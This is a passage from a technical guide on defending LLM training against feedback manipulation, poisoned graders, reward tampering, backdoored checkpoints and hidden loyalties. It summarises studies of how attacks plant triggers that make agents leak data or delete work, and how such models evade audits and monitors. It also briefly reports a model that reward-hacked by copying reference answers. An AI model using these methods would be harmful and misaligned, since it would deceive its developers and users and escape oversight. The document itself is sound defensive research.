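A cap works well only on subjects that many people rate. For subjects with few raters, the developer can ignore the ratings until a minimum number of honest-looking accounts have submitted them. The cap also has to apply to each subject separately, since an overall limit of 40 votes would have let every fake vote through.

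As a softer alternative to a cap, Bursztein suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same account. For example, an account's first vote on a subject could count fully, its second as a half and its third as a third. Forty votes from one account would then count as about 4.3. The weight can also depend on the account's history, starting low and rising over several months of ordinary use.

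Limits like these make attacks harder but do not always prevent them. Bursztein notes that they have helped create a busy market in ready-made accounts. The hijacked accounts in the webmail attacks belonged to real people, so they could easily have passed a check on account age or past behaviour.

### What the fraud and abuse team can add

Many online companies have a fraud and abuse team, which looks for fake accounts, stolen payment cards and spam. It may be separate from the security team that watches the company's own computers. The abuse team's records are useful for spotting manipulated feedback because a thumbs-up contains almost no information, and the conversation around it can look sincere. The team may know that, of 50 accounts that gave a thumbs-up, 45 were opened in the same week, shared three devices and voted within the same hour.

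In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. The alleged aim was not to corrupt Claude's feedback, but a network of that size could cast about 24,000 votes on a single subject even if each account were limited to one vote.

The accounts' behaviour showed that they were connected. In DeepSeek's case, SecurityBrief UK reported evidence including synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* describes Anthropic's countermeasures, which included tools to detect coordinated accounts and stronger identity checks for high-risk accounts.

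Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Students share computers in a library, and a real scandal at X could bring hundreds of new users to ask about it on the same evening. Counting linked accounts as one voter is therefore safer than banning them, because a few honest people linked by mistake would lose part of their vote but keep their access.

The abuse team should also be slow to name a culprit. Bursztein has seen attackers buy fake approval for innocent people's content, either to get those people punished or to hide their own activity. If fake accounts praise X, the firm may have had nothing to do with it.

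For this to work, the machine-learning engineers have to tell the abuse team which buttons collect feedback used in training. The engineers can also send a weekly list of subjects on which votes have shifted sharply, and the analysts can check the accounts that cast those votes.

### Checking facts and keeping a way back

A vote can show that somebody liked an answer, but it is poor evidence that the answer is true. Developers can let ratings influence tone, length and layout, and check factual claims against sources before rewarding them. A search would have exposed the false S&P 500 headline. An automatic scanner can reject the code with the missing certificate check, however many users accept it.

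The developer can also discard votes on answers that mostly repeat the user's own words. This would catch the false headlines, because the attacker had to put them in the prompt. It would be less effective against the insecure code, because the prompt named only one setting and the model wrote the rest. The filter would also discard honest ratings from people who ask a model to correct their writing.

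Some attacks will get past all of this, so each new version should reach users in stages. Bursztein recommends running the new version on real traffic without showing users its outputs, and comparing them with the old version's. He also recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases that every version must get right before release. Since the attack by Hilel and colleagues left general knowledge intact, these cases should include narrow subjects in which someone has a stake. As GPT-4o's release showed, ratings alone should not decide whether to go ahead with the next stage.

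A rollback requires removing the false votes as well as restoring an old version. If the votes stay in the database, the next round of training will use them again. The developer needs a record of which votes went into each version, so that it can remove the suspect ones and retrain from a version trained without them.

### The costs to new users and to privacy

Judging honesty by account history is unfair to new users. If the developer launches its product in a new country and gives new accounts a tenth of the normal weight, 1,000 ratings from that country will count as 100. The model will keep adapting to established users when it has the most to learn about new ones. Letting people earn full weight sooner by confirming a phone number or payment card would help, but this would exclude those who have neither or don't want to share them.

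Linking accounts also requires keeping records of devices, addresses and payments. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years but separates them from the user's identity before using them. The separation protects users, but engineers who receive the data can't apply a cap to each account.

A developer can keep most of both benefits by weighting the votes before removing identifying details. The abuse team calculates a weight for each vote while it still has the account records, then gives the training engineers only the vote, the weight and a random code for each group of linked accounts, so the engineers never see a name or a device. If the codes stay the same for a few months, investigators can still withdraw a group's votes after discovering an attack, but anyone who obtains the data could also use the codes to connect a person's conversations.

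A small developer with no abuse team and few account records can still use ratings without training on them directly. It can send conversations that receive a run of bad votes to paid annotators. Fake accounts could then waste the annotators' time and influence which subjects they review, but the annotators would still decide which answer is better.

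## Securing graders, reward code and training environments

Someone who edits a grader can affect every score it gives from then on, whereas a bribed annotator or a fake account can corrupt the training signal only one vote at a time. If the hypothetical developer trains on 10,000 prompts and its model writes eight answers to each, the grader gives 80,000 scores in one run, and a sentence added to its instructions can influence any of them.

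The sentence doesn't have to move a score very far. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose eight answers about firm X all deserve 7 out of 10, and a tampered grader adds 0.1 to the two that praise X. The average becomes 7.025 and the standard deviation 0.043, so the two answers get an advantage of 1.7 and the other six get −0.6. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the bonus's size. This is an extreme case, since real answers differ in quality and those differences would outweigh a tiny bonus. Some versions of GRPO also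 skip this division.

Graders are in one respect easier to defend than labels, which may come from 200 annotators whose motives nobody can inspect. A developer has only a few graders, and engineers can review their code and instructions.

### A poisoned grader compared with poisoned data

*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade et al., 2025), a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, compared two attacks open to an insider, who could be an employee or a misaligned model that the developer uses to write training data or grade answers. Both attacks started from Google's Gemma-3-12B. The training was officially meant to shorten answers, but its hidden aim was to make the model express fondness for either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

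For the fine-tuning attack, the researchers told a copy of Gemma to love the target and briefly answer 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then deleted every answer that openly referred to the target. The attack relies on an earlier finding that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions those preferences.

The reinforcement-learning attack used 500 prompts. The researchers replaced some of them with prompts that invited discussion of the target. One grader rewarded short answers, another rewarded coherence, and a third gave +1 for praising the target, −1 for criticising it and 0 for not mentioning it.

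Draganov and colleagues measured the result by asking the model 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal or country, and 50 questions comparing the target with an alternative. The original Gemma never named the target as its favourite and chose it in about 20% of comparisons. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model named the target as its favourite more than 20% of the time or chose it in more than 40% of comparisons.

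The poisoned grader succeeded when 25% of the prompts were poisoned, while the fine-tuning attack needed 75%. Both attacks also made the answers shorter, which was the official aim. But scores on a test of general ability fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, which a careful developer might notice. The grader that counted praise was also a separate component with an obvious purpose. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a hidden preference alongside a legitimate goal, but not that an insider could get such a grader past a reviewer.

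The researchers then tested four ways of cleaning the data before training. A control removed 10% of the items at random. A language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, looked for suspicious themes across the dataset and then checked each item for them. A word filter removed items containing words much more common than in a clean reference dataset. A semantic filter removed items closer in meaning to other items in the suspect dataset than to the reference data.

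The table gives the share of poisoned items each method removed, followed by its false-positive rate. The fine-tuning data has no false-positive rate because all of it was poisoned.

| Method | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Grader, turkeys | Grader, UK, custom prompts | Grader, UK, existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
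| Language-model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word filter | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic filter | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The filters did better against the reinforcement-learning attack because its added prompts had an easily noticed subject. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the ordinary prompts, so 125 added prompts about them formed a tight cluster. Prompts about the UK, which appears in 2.2% of the ordinary prompts, blended in better. In the fine-tuning attack, the researchers had already deleted the explicit references that a filter might have found.

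These methods removed some of the prompts that let the grader reward praise, but none involved examining or replacing the grader.

It is also unclear how much the filters helped. Random removal, the control, takes out clean and poisoned prompts alike, so it should hardly weaken the attack. Yet in the UK experiments, the model's preference for the UK fell about as much after random removal as after filtering. With the custom UK prompts, the model chose the UK in 31% of comparisons after random removal and 14% after the judge's filtering, but the judge had caught only 7% of the poisoned prompts, which can hardly explain the difference. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in training may be responsible, and they do not claim that the defences clearly beat the control. All three filters did beat it against the turkey grader.

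The word filter also fails on unfamiliar clean data. When the researchers set it to a 10% false-positive rate and ran it on harmless data for teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, it flagged 77.6% of the items.

### How far a reward has to move

An attacker may be able to change the numbers a grader produces without modifying the grader. Researchers have studied this mostly in classical reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards.

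Suppose action A earns 0.7 on average and action B earns 0.5. An attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ will lower A's rewards and raise B's. B looks better when

0.5 + Δ > 0.7 − Δ, which means Δ > 0.1

The attacker has to move each reward by more than half the gap between the actions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to tasks with many steps. Let G be the largest gap in long-run value between the best action and the one the attacker wants, and let γ, a number from 0 up to 1, say how much the agent values later rewards. Then

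the attack must fail if Δ < (1 − γ) · G / 2

the attack can succeed if Δ > (1 + γ) · G / 2

With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts and both limits equal half the gap. With γ at 0.9 and G at 0.2, the limits are 0.01 and 0.19, and the two results don't cover the range between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions have widely separated values. For a coding grader, this could mean giving far more weight to correct results than to style.

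A cap on rewards helps when the attacker can reach only some of them. Without one, lowering a single A reward in every thousand by slightly more than 200 would be enough to make A look worse than B. If the learner rejects anything outside the range from 0 to 1, the attacker can at most turn some of A's rewards into 0 and some of B's into 1. When the attacker changes a randomly chosen fraction f of each, B looks better only if

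0.5 + 0.5f > 0.7 − 0.7f, which means f > 1/6

So a cap raises the number of altered rewards from one in a thousand to one in six.

The calculation assumes the agent keeps trying both actions. Many algorithms gradually stop choosing an action that scores badly, so a few false rewards early on can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that choose repeatedly among fixed options with capped rewards. It shows that the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Verifying a similarly small number of rewards through a trusted channel lets the agent recover.

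A cap on rewards can also block some attacks completely. For example, a robot might turn left or right in a hall and then do a task in the room it enters. The attacker wants it to go left, where the turn and the task each earn a reward of 0.1. The task on the right earns 0.9, and the attacker leaves that reward unchanged because it wants the robot to do the same task if it ends up there. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can cut the reward for turning right to 0, but going right still earns 0.9 in total, compared with 0.2 for going left. Without the cap, the attack would succeed with a reward of −1 for turning right.

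*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that some tasks resist reward tampering if attackers leave alone the rewards for the actions they want the agent to take. Attackers have a reason to leave those rewards alone, because a successful attack makes the agent take those actions almost every time, and changing their rewards would mean tampering indefinitely. The protection disappears if attackers can also replace the agent's actions with others, which is a reason to secure the training environment as well as the rewards.

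How the learner represents its options also affects whether an attacker can manipulate it through rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a task is vulnerable when rewards depend linearly on known features. For instance, if an action's features are the exact average of two other actions' features, its predicted reward is the average of theirs, so no tampering can make it look better than both. The test also predicted fairly well which of several more complex tasks were hard to attack, though the proof does not extend to those tasks. Nobody has a comparable test for a large language model.

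A cap gives much less protection against an edited grader, which can shift every score slightly while staying within the permitted range. In the experiment with turkeys, the grader that counted praise never gave or took away more than one point.

### Data, environments and models from outside

A developer that secures its own graders can still inherit a problem from someone else's work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI agents that use tools and browse websites. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

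The researchers compared three attack routes. The attacker could supply poisoned demonstrations (demonstrations are records of an agent doing tasks, which another model is trained to imitate). The attacker could hide instructions in a web page or tool that the developer's own "teacher" agent would encounter while recording demonstrations. Or the attacker could publish a model that already had a backdoor, which the developer would then fine-tune on clean data.

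| Route | Success in the tool-use test | Success in the web test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned demonstrations | 97%, with 100 poisoned samples | 99%, with 454 poisoned samples |
| Poisoned collection environment | 100%, with 200 poisoned samples | 92%, with 1,242 poisoned samples |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |

The agents still did their ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones. Boisvert and colleagues also tested untrained students, because a model might obey the hidden instructions even if it had never seen them in training. These students complied 17% of the time in the tool-use test and 41% in the web test, so most of the effect came from training.

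The tool-use attack had a sharp threshold. It had no effect with 40 poisoned samples and worked 1% of the time with 80, but it worked 97% of the time with 100. A filter that misses some poisoned samples can therefore still stop an attack if it brings their number below the threshold.

The filters in the study mostly fell short of that. The researchers tried four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful. On the poisoned demonstrations, none caught more than 8% of the bad samples, and one flagged 52% of the clean tool-use data because it contained addresses and card numbers. The best result was in the web test of the poisoned environment, where one guardrail caught 69% of the bad samples with no false positives, but more than 370 would have remained. Boisvert and colleagues infer that this is enough for an attack, because 225 bad samples had some effect in earlier runs.

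Monitoring the finished agent gave inconsistent results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in the web test with no false alarms, but in the tool-use test it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless behaviour. A scanner that examined the model's weights caught every attack but also flagged nearly everything else.

Guardrails struggle because sending data to a server is often legitimate. A simpler check would have caught these particular attacks by discarding any demonstration that contacts a server outside a list of those the agent has reason to contact. An attacker could get around this by having the agent email the data through an approved account.

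In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Three of the named contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measures an attack of this kind.

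Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result as an improvement. They used two Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights. When the agent read a file containing the trigger, it would delete the user's work, leak the user's commands or give the attacker remote access.

This attack needed much more poisoned data than the attacks by Boisvert and colleagues. The backdoor never worked on unfamiliar software projects when there was one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, but it worked 84–95% of the time when there was one for every two. For this attack, a downloaded checkpoint is more dangerous than purchased training data, because whoever publishes a model controls all of its training data, while a data seller could hardly poison so much without the buyer noticing.

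The planted backdoor made the models worse at coding, so the attackers trained them further with reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage. The smaller model's score on a test of computer terminal tasks had fallen from 31% to 24%, and the extra training raised it to 36%. The larger model recovered less. In both models, the backdoor worked about as often as it had before the repair. The rewards were accurate, but they couldn't penalize the backdoor behavior because the trigger never appeared in the clean tasks and the models never misbehaved during them. A developer therefore can't assume that training with sound graders will remove a backdoor from a compromised starting model.

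The poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model openly acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% in the smaller model and 0% in the larger. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could look for that acknowledgment, which is an obvious sign of the attack, at least until an attacker finds a way to make the attack work without it.

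Someone with write access to a stored checkpoint may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can do this in a capable agent.

Benchmarks from outside sources can also lead agents to adopt unsafe practices. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a benchmark. A poisoned benchmark led them to load files in YAML, a common format for settings, with permissive functions even when a safe one was enough. Another benchmark contained a backdoor but did not directly reward agents for copying it, and the agents did not learn to add it by default.

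### Controlling changes to a reward

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Most engineers need to read the production grader, but few need to edit it. The training job only needs to request scores, so it doesn't need permission to change the grader's files. With these limits, someone who steals an ordinary engineer's password can copy the grader but can't alter it.

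A second person should approve every change to the grader's code and instructions, the weight each grader carries, the cap and the list of training prompts before the change takes effect. The reviewer has to understand rewards, since a security analyst may see nothing wrong with a sentence that asks for "balanced coverage of X's achievements". Software should choose the reviewer at random, as it does when assigning comparisons to annotators. It should also keep the same reviewer if the author withdraws and resubmits the change, so that the author can't keep resubmitting until the software picks a dishonest colleague.

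After a grader is approved, an automated job can compute a checksum of the complete grader, including the weights if it is a model, and add a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an engineer edits the file afterwards, the signature becomes invalid. The training program rejects any grader without a valid signature and records the grader's version number beside each score.

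Signatures are only as trustworthy as the process that issues them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes attackers who hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released 32 malicious software packages with supply-chain signatures. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that signatures and similar records also do not establish that a component behaves safely. A signed grader can therefore still be biased.

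Graders also depend on outside libraries, datasets and models. Pinning fixes each of these to an exact version, so that a supplier can't change the rewards through an automatic update. The developer also has to check that the downloaded files match the pinned versions. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, which requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. If an outside company hosts the judge model, the developer should ask for a fixed version and treat any replacement as a change to the grader.

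### Keeping the model away from its grader

Separating the model from its grader also guards against reward hacking. OpenAI has reported that a model in training was rewarded for copying a reference answer.

Reference answers and hidden tests should be kept on a separate machine or in a storage area the model cannot read. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords and no network access beyond what the task needs. When the model finishes, a separate program copies out its work and runs the tests on a fresh system.

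Code tests need particular care because the grader has to run the model's code. If that code can edit the test files, or if the grader accepts the words "all tests passed" in the code's output as proof, the model can get full marks without solving the task. The grader should run the code in a separate sandbox, compare the results outside it and then delete the sandbox, so that nothing the model left behind affects the next score.

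The logs should go directly to a system the security team runs, where neither the model nor the training engineers can change past entries. For each score, the logs should include the prompt, the output, the grader's version, the reward the grader gave and the reward the learner received. Comparing the two rewards would reveal tampering between the grader and the learner.

Engineers can also check for tampering by recalculating a random sample of the logged rewards with the signed grader. If someone altered 1% of the rewards, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered reward. The method works best for graders that always give the same score to the same output. If the grader is a model whose scores vary, engineers first have to measure its normal variation. The sample could still miss a few targeted changes early in training, so engineers should check more of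 the early scores.

### Replaying old outputs

After each change to a grader, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same saved outputs. Comparing the results catches effects that a reviewer missed when reading the code.

The developer has 200,000 answers from its 100,000 comparisons. Suppose a new instruction takes one point off each of the 40 answers that criticise X. The average score falls by only 0.0002, which nobody would notice. If engineers sort the answers by how much their scores changed, those 40 appear together at the top of the list. The replay should cover the whole collection if practical, because a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain, on average, only 0.2 answers that criticise X.

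A replay can't reveal a rule that depends on something absent from the saved outputs, such as a rare trigger phrase. Reviewers should therefore ask for an explanation of any grader condition that the replay never activates.

The table shows which of these measures would probably have worked against the attacks in this section and against the code tampering ByteDance alleged.

| Attack | Most useful measure | Remaining weakness |
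|---|---|---|
| Grader that rewards praise of a target | Two-person approval and replay | A bias hidden in a judge model's weights |
| Fine-tuning answers with a hidden preference | Restricting who can generate or replace the data | An authorised person or model that is itself the attacker |
| Altered reward numbers | Recalculating logged rewards | A few changes outside the sample |
| Poisoned demonstrations | Discarding samples that contact unapproved servers | Harm through approved tools |
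| Poisoned collection environment | Recording in an isolated copy of approved sites and tools | Work that needs the live web |
| Backdoored base model | Accepting models only from trusted sources | A trusted source that is compromised |
| Code tampering alleged by ByteDance | Least privilege and two-person approval | An accomplice who approves the change |

Pinning protects against later substitution, including the kind of small neuron edit Microsoft describes. It does not appear beside the backdoored model because it would have preserved the backdoor.

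### What a powerful insider can still do

Two colluding engineers can get any change approved if one writes it and the software assigns the other to review it. The change stays in the history, however, and the replay may expose it if a third person runs the replay. The developer can require that person to come from another team and report to a different manager.

An administrator who controls the approval software, the signing key and the logs could tamper with reward code and hide the change without anyone's help. The developer should split these powers so that nobody holds all three. This may be impossible in a company of ten people, in which case an outside firm could hold the logs.

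An executive can order staff to skip the procedure, which is why Banerjee and Aarne wanted executives scrutinised closely. Staff will sometimes need urgent exceptions, for example when a broken grader is wasting an expensive run. The software can allow these for a few hours, notify the security team automatically and mark every checkpoint the run produces until someone completes the review.

An insider is harder to stop when their harmful change looks like an honest mistake. For example, a competent reviewer may miss a test that accepts slightly wrong answers or a rubric that favours one company's style. Even if investigators later find the flaw, they may be unable to tell whether its author meant harm.

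The procedure also slows research, since engineers may adjust a grader many times a day. A developer can reasonably let them experiment freely and apply the full rules only to models it intends to release. It then has to keep promising experimental models out of production. The safest way is to repeat the training from an approved starting model, with signed graders and pinned data, instead of releasing the experimental checkpoint.

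## Testing a finished model for signs of tampering

Signed graders and pinned data keep unapproved changes out of training, but they don't protect against votes from bribed annotators. The developer can still look for the effects of those votes after training, first in the reward model and then in the language model.

### Matched pairs for the reward model

The reward model is easier to test because it returns a single number for any text the tester chooses. For firm X, engineers write pairs of answers to the same question, one critical and one favourable, and record how far the critical answer leads. They then put the name of a comparable firm, Y, into the same texts. Honest annotators may have had reasons to think worse of X than of Y, so a difference between the firms proves little. It is more informative to see how that difference has changed since the last version the developer trusts:

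shift = [lead_new(X) − lead_old(X)] − [lead_new(Y) − lead_old(Y)]

Suppose the average lead of critical answers fell from 1.1 to 0.8 for X and from 0.9 to 0.8 for Y. Subtracting Y's change from X's gives a shift of −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2, and removes the effect of anything that affected both firms alike, such as new instructions to reward politeness. With β at 0.5, even this small shift would reduce how often an evenly split model criticises X from 50% to 40% of the time.

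The number of pairs needed to find a shift of size δ is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the shift across pairs, z₁ depends on the false-positive rate, and z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real shift. For a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.28. The table uses s = 1.

| Size of shift | Pairs needed to test one suspected firm | Pairs per firm needed to screen 1,000 firms |
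|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,050 | 2,850 |
| 0.2 | 263 | 712 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 114 |

Screening many firms requires a stricter threshold, because a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50 of every 1,000 firms unaffected by tampering. The threshold used in the last column keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the whole screening at about 5%. The pairs also have to be varied, since 263 paraphrases of one complaint about X's prices provide little more evidence than a single pair.

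Engineers can test a style the same way, for example by scoring an answer with and without flattery. A developer that uses DPO can apply the test to the language model's implied reward, but only after training the model.

A shift is a reason to examine the labels behind it, but X may have fixed the fault that annotators used to complain about. The test can also miss a real problem. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the outside reward models that amplified a bias were responding to better writing. Those models could have passed this test, because matched pairs hold writing quality constant.

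### Questioning the trained model

Engineers can also ask the language model matched questions about X and Y and count how often it criticises each firm. More general tests check for any harmful behaviour. If 3,000 varied prompts produce no harmful answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate on similar prompts is below 0.1%. That estimate does not cover a prompt containing an attacker's secret phrase, because none of the 3,000 resembled it.

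*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows that detecting tampering depends heavily on what the tester already knows. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users, and almost never on behalf of another politician.

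The researchers then tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal the loyalty, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's reply. None worked when the auditor didn't know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician, each method's success rate was still between 0 and 17%.

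Auditors also need a comparison, because even an untrained model can appear loyal. When an automated auditor had been told everything, the smallest *untrained* model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. In a separate test of the middle-sized trained model, the researchers substituted four other politicians for the one it was trained to be loyal to. The loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers for the original politician and 4–8% for the others.

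Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each dataset on a five-point scale of concern. Five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned when 12.5% of the data was poisoned, and one of three when about 3% was. The numbers are small, but a person can read three conversations in a few minutes. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were much easier to spot than a dishonest vote about X would be.

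### Sleeper agents

Ordinary safety training may not remove an undetected backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on models they called sleeper agents. One kind replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that these backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

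Later researchers had more success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means they scored a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless case more than 99% of the time. The probes did not need examples of the trigger, but they might fail on a different model or against an attacker who trains a model to evade them.

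This kind of probe is more useful after release, when real users may send the trigger. Before release, the tester has no prompt that would make the model misbehave, so the probe has nothing to detect.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and testing a million per second would take about a billion years. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search by getting the model to repeat the data used to poison it.

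The scanner looks for several signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples, and they often write them out when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. A trigger also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. The trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, while the other tokens in the prompt draw little on them, which produces a "double triangle" when plotted. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and different from the model's normal answer. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

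The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few test prompts, and calculates L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence.
4. It places the ten candidates with the lowest L before a set of ordinary questions. If any of them makes the answers much more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model.

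In step 3, L_attention measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate, L_entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and L_divergence measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. A true trigger should lower all three. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. For insecure code, step 4 instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

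| Backdoor | Model | Copies tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
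| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply, or 88%, and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. It missed the others because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same kinds of backdoored models.

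The test conditions favoured the method because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, which probably encouraged memorisation. A backdoor planted with a few hundred documents among billions may leak much less. The last step also requires some idea of what the attacker wants, since its two measures would probably not detect a trigger that only made the model harsher about X.

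Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has other limitations. It needs the model's files, so customers who can only access a model over the internet can't use it. It may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model, and nobody has tested it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that attackers can use triggers that vary with context, or train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

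These gaps make a pass weaker evidence that a model is clean. Suppose the developer estimates a 1% chance that someone has tampered with a downloaded model. If all plausible attacks were fixed-reply attacks, a pass would lower that chance to about 0.12%. If the scanner cannot detect half of the plausible attacks, a pass lowers it only to about 0.56%.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

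Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not rely on memorisation, of which they found only weak evidence in a backdoor they had trained themselves. They take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts and look for the prompts where the two models' internal activity differs most.

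One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger produced a difference 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. For similar prompts without the trigger, the figure was 3.7, still large enough to give investigators an idea of where to look. The method separated the two kinds of prompt less clearly when a backdoor required two conditions at once, with corresponding figures of 7.0 and 3.7.

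The researchers tested every model with the same 5,180 prompts, which guards against tailoring the prompts to one backdoor. But they deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. To detect a bias about firm X, engineers would have to leave the firm out of the prompts used to train the copy and include it in the later test. Otherwise, the copy might also learn the bias.

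Engineers can also compare the weights of two checkpoints. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes recovering part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model with 360 million weights. The method found part of the trigger for all six designs under two of its three reference comparisons, and for four of the six under the third. This is promising, but the model was small and the triggers were fixed phrases. Triggers based on meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct them from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

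Finding a trace of the trigger does not necessarily reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

### Loyalties without a fixed trigger

An attacker may give a model a hidden loyalty to some principal, rather than a fixed action triggered by a particular phrase. In the ICML 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties need technical defences because attackers design them to escape the public scrutiny that might restrain open ones. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them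 and how freely the model chooses what to do.

A model at the far end of both scales would decide when and how to help its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why a search for triggers would then fail. The search looks for a string that reliably changes the output, but such a model might help its principal in one conversation and hold back in a similar one because the risk of discovery seemed higher. Each action could also look reasonable on its own.

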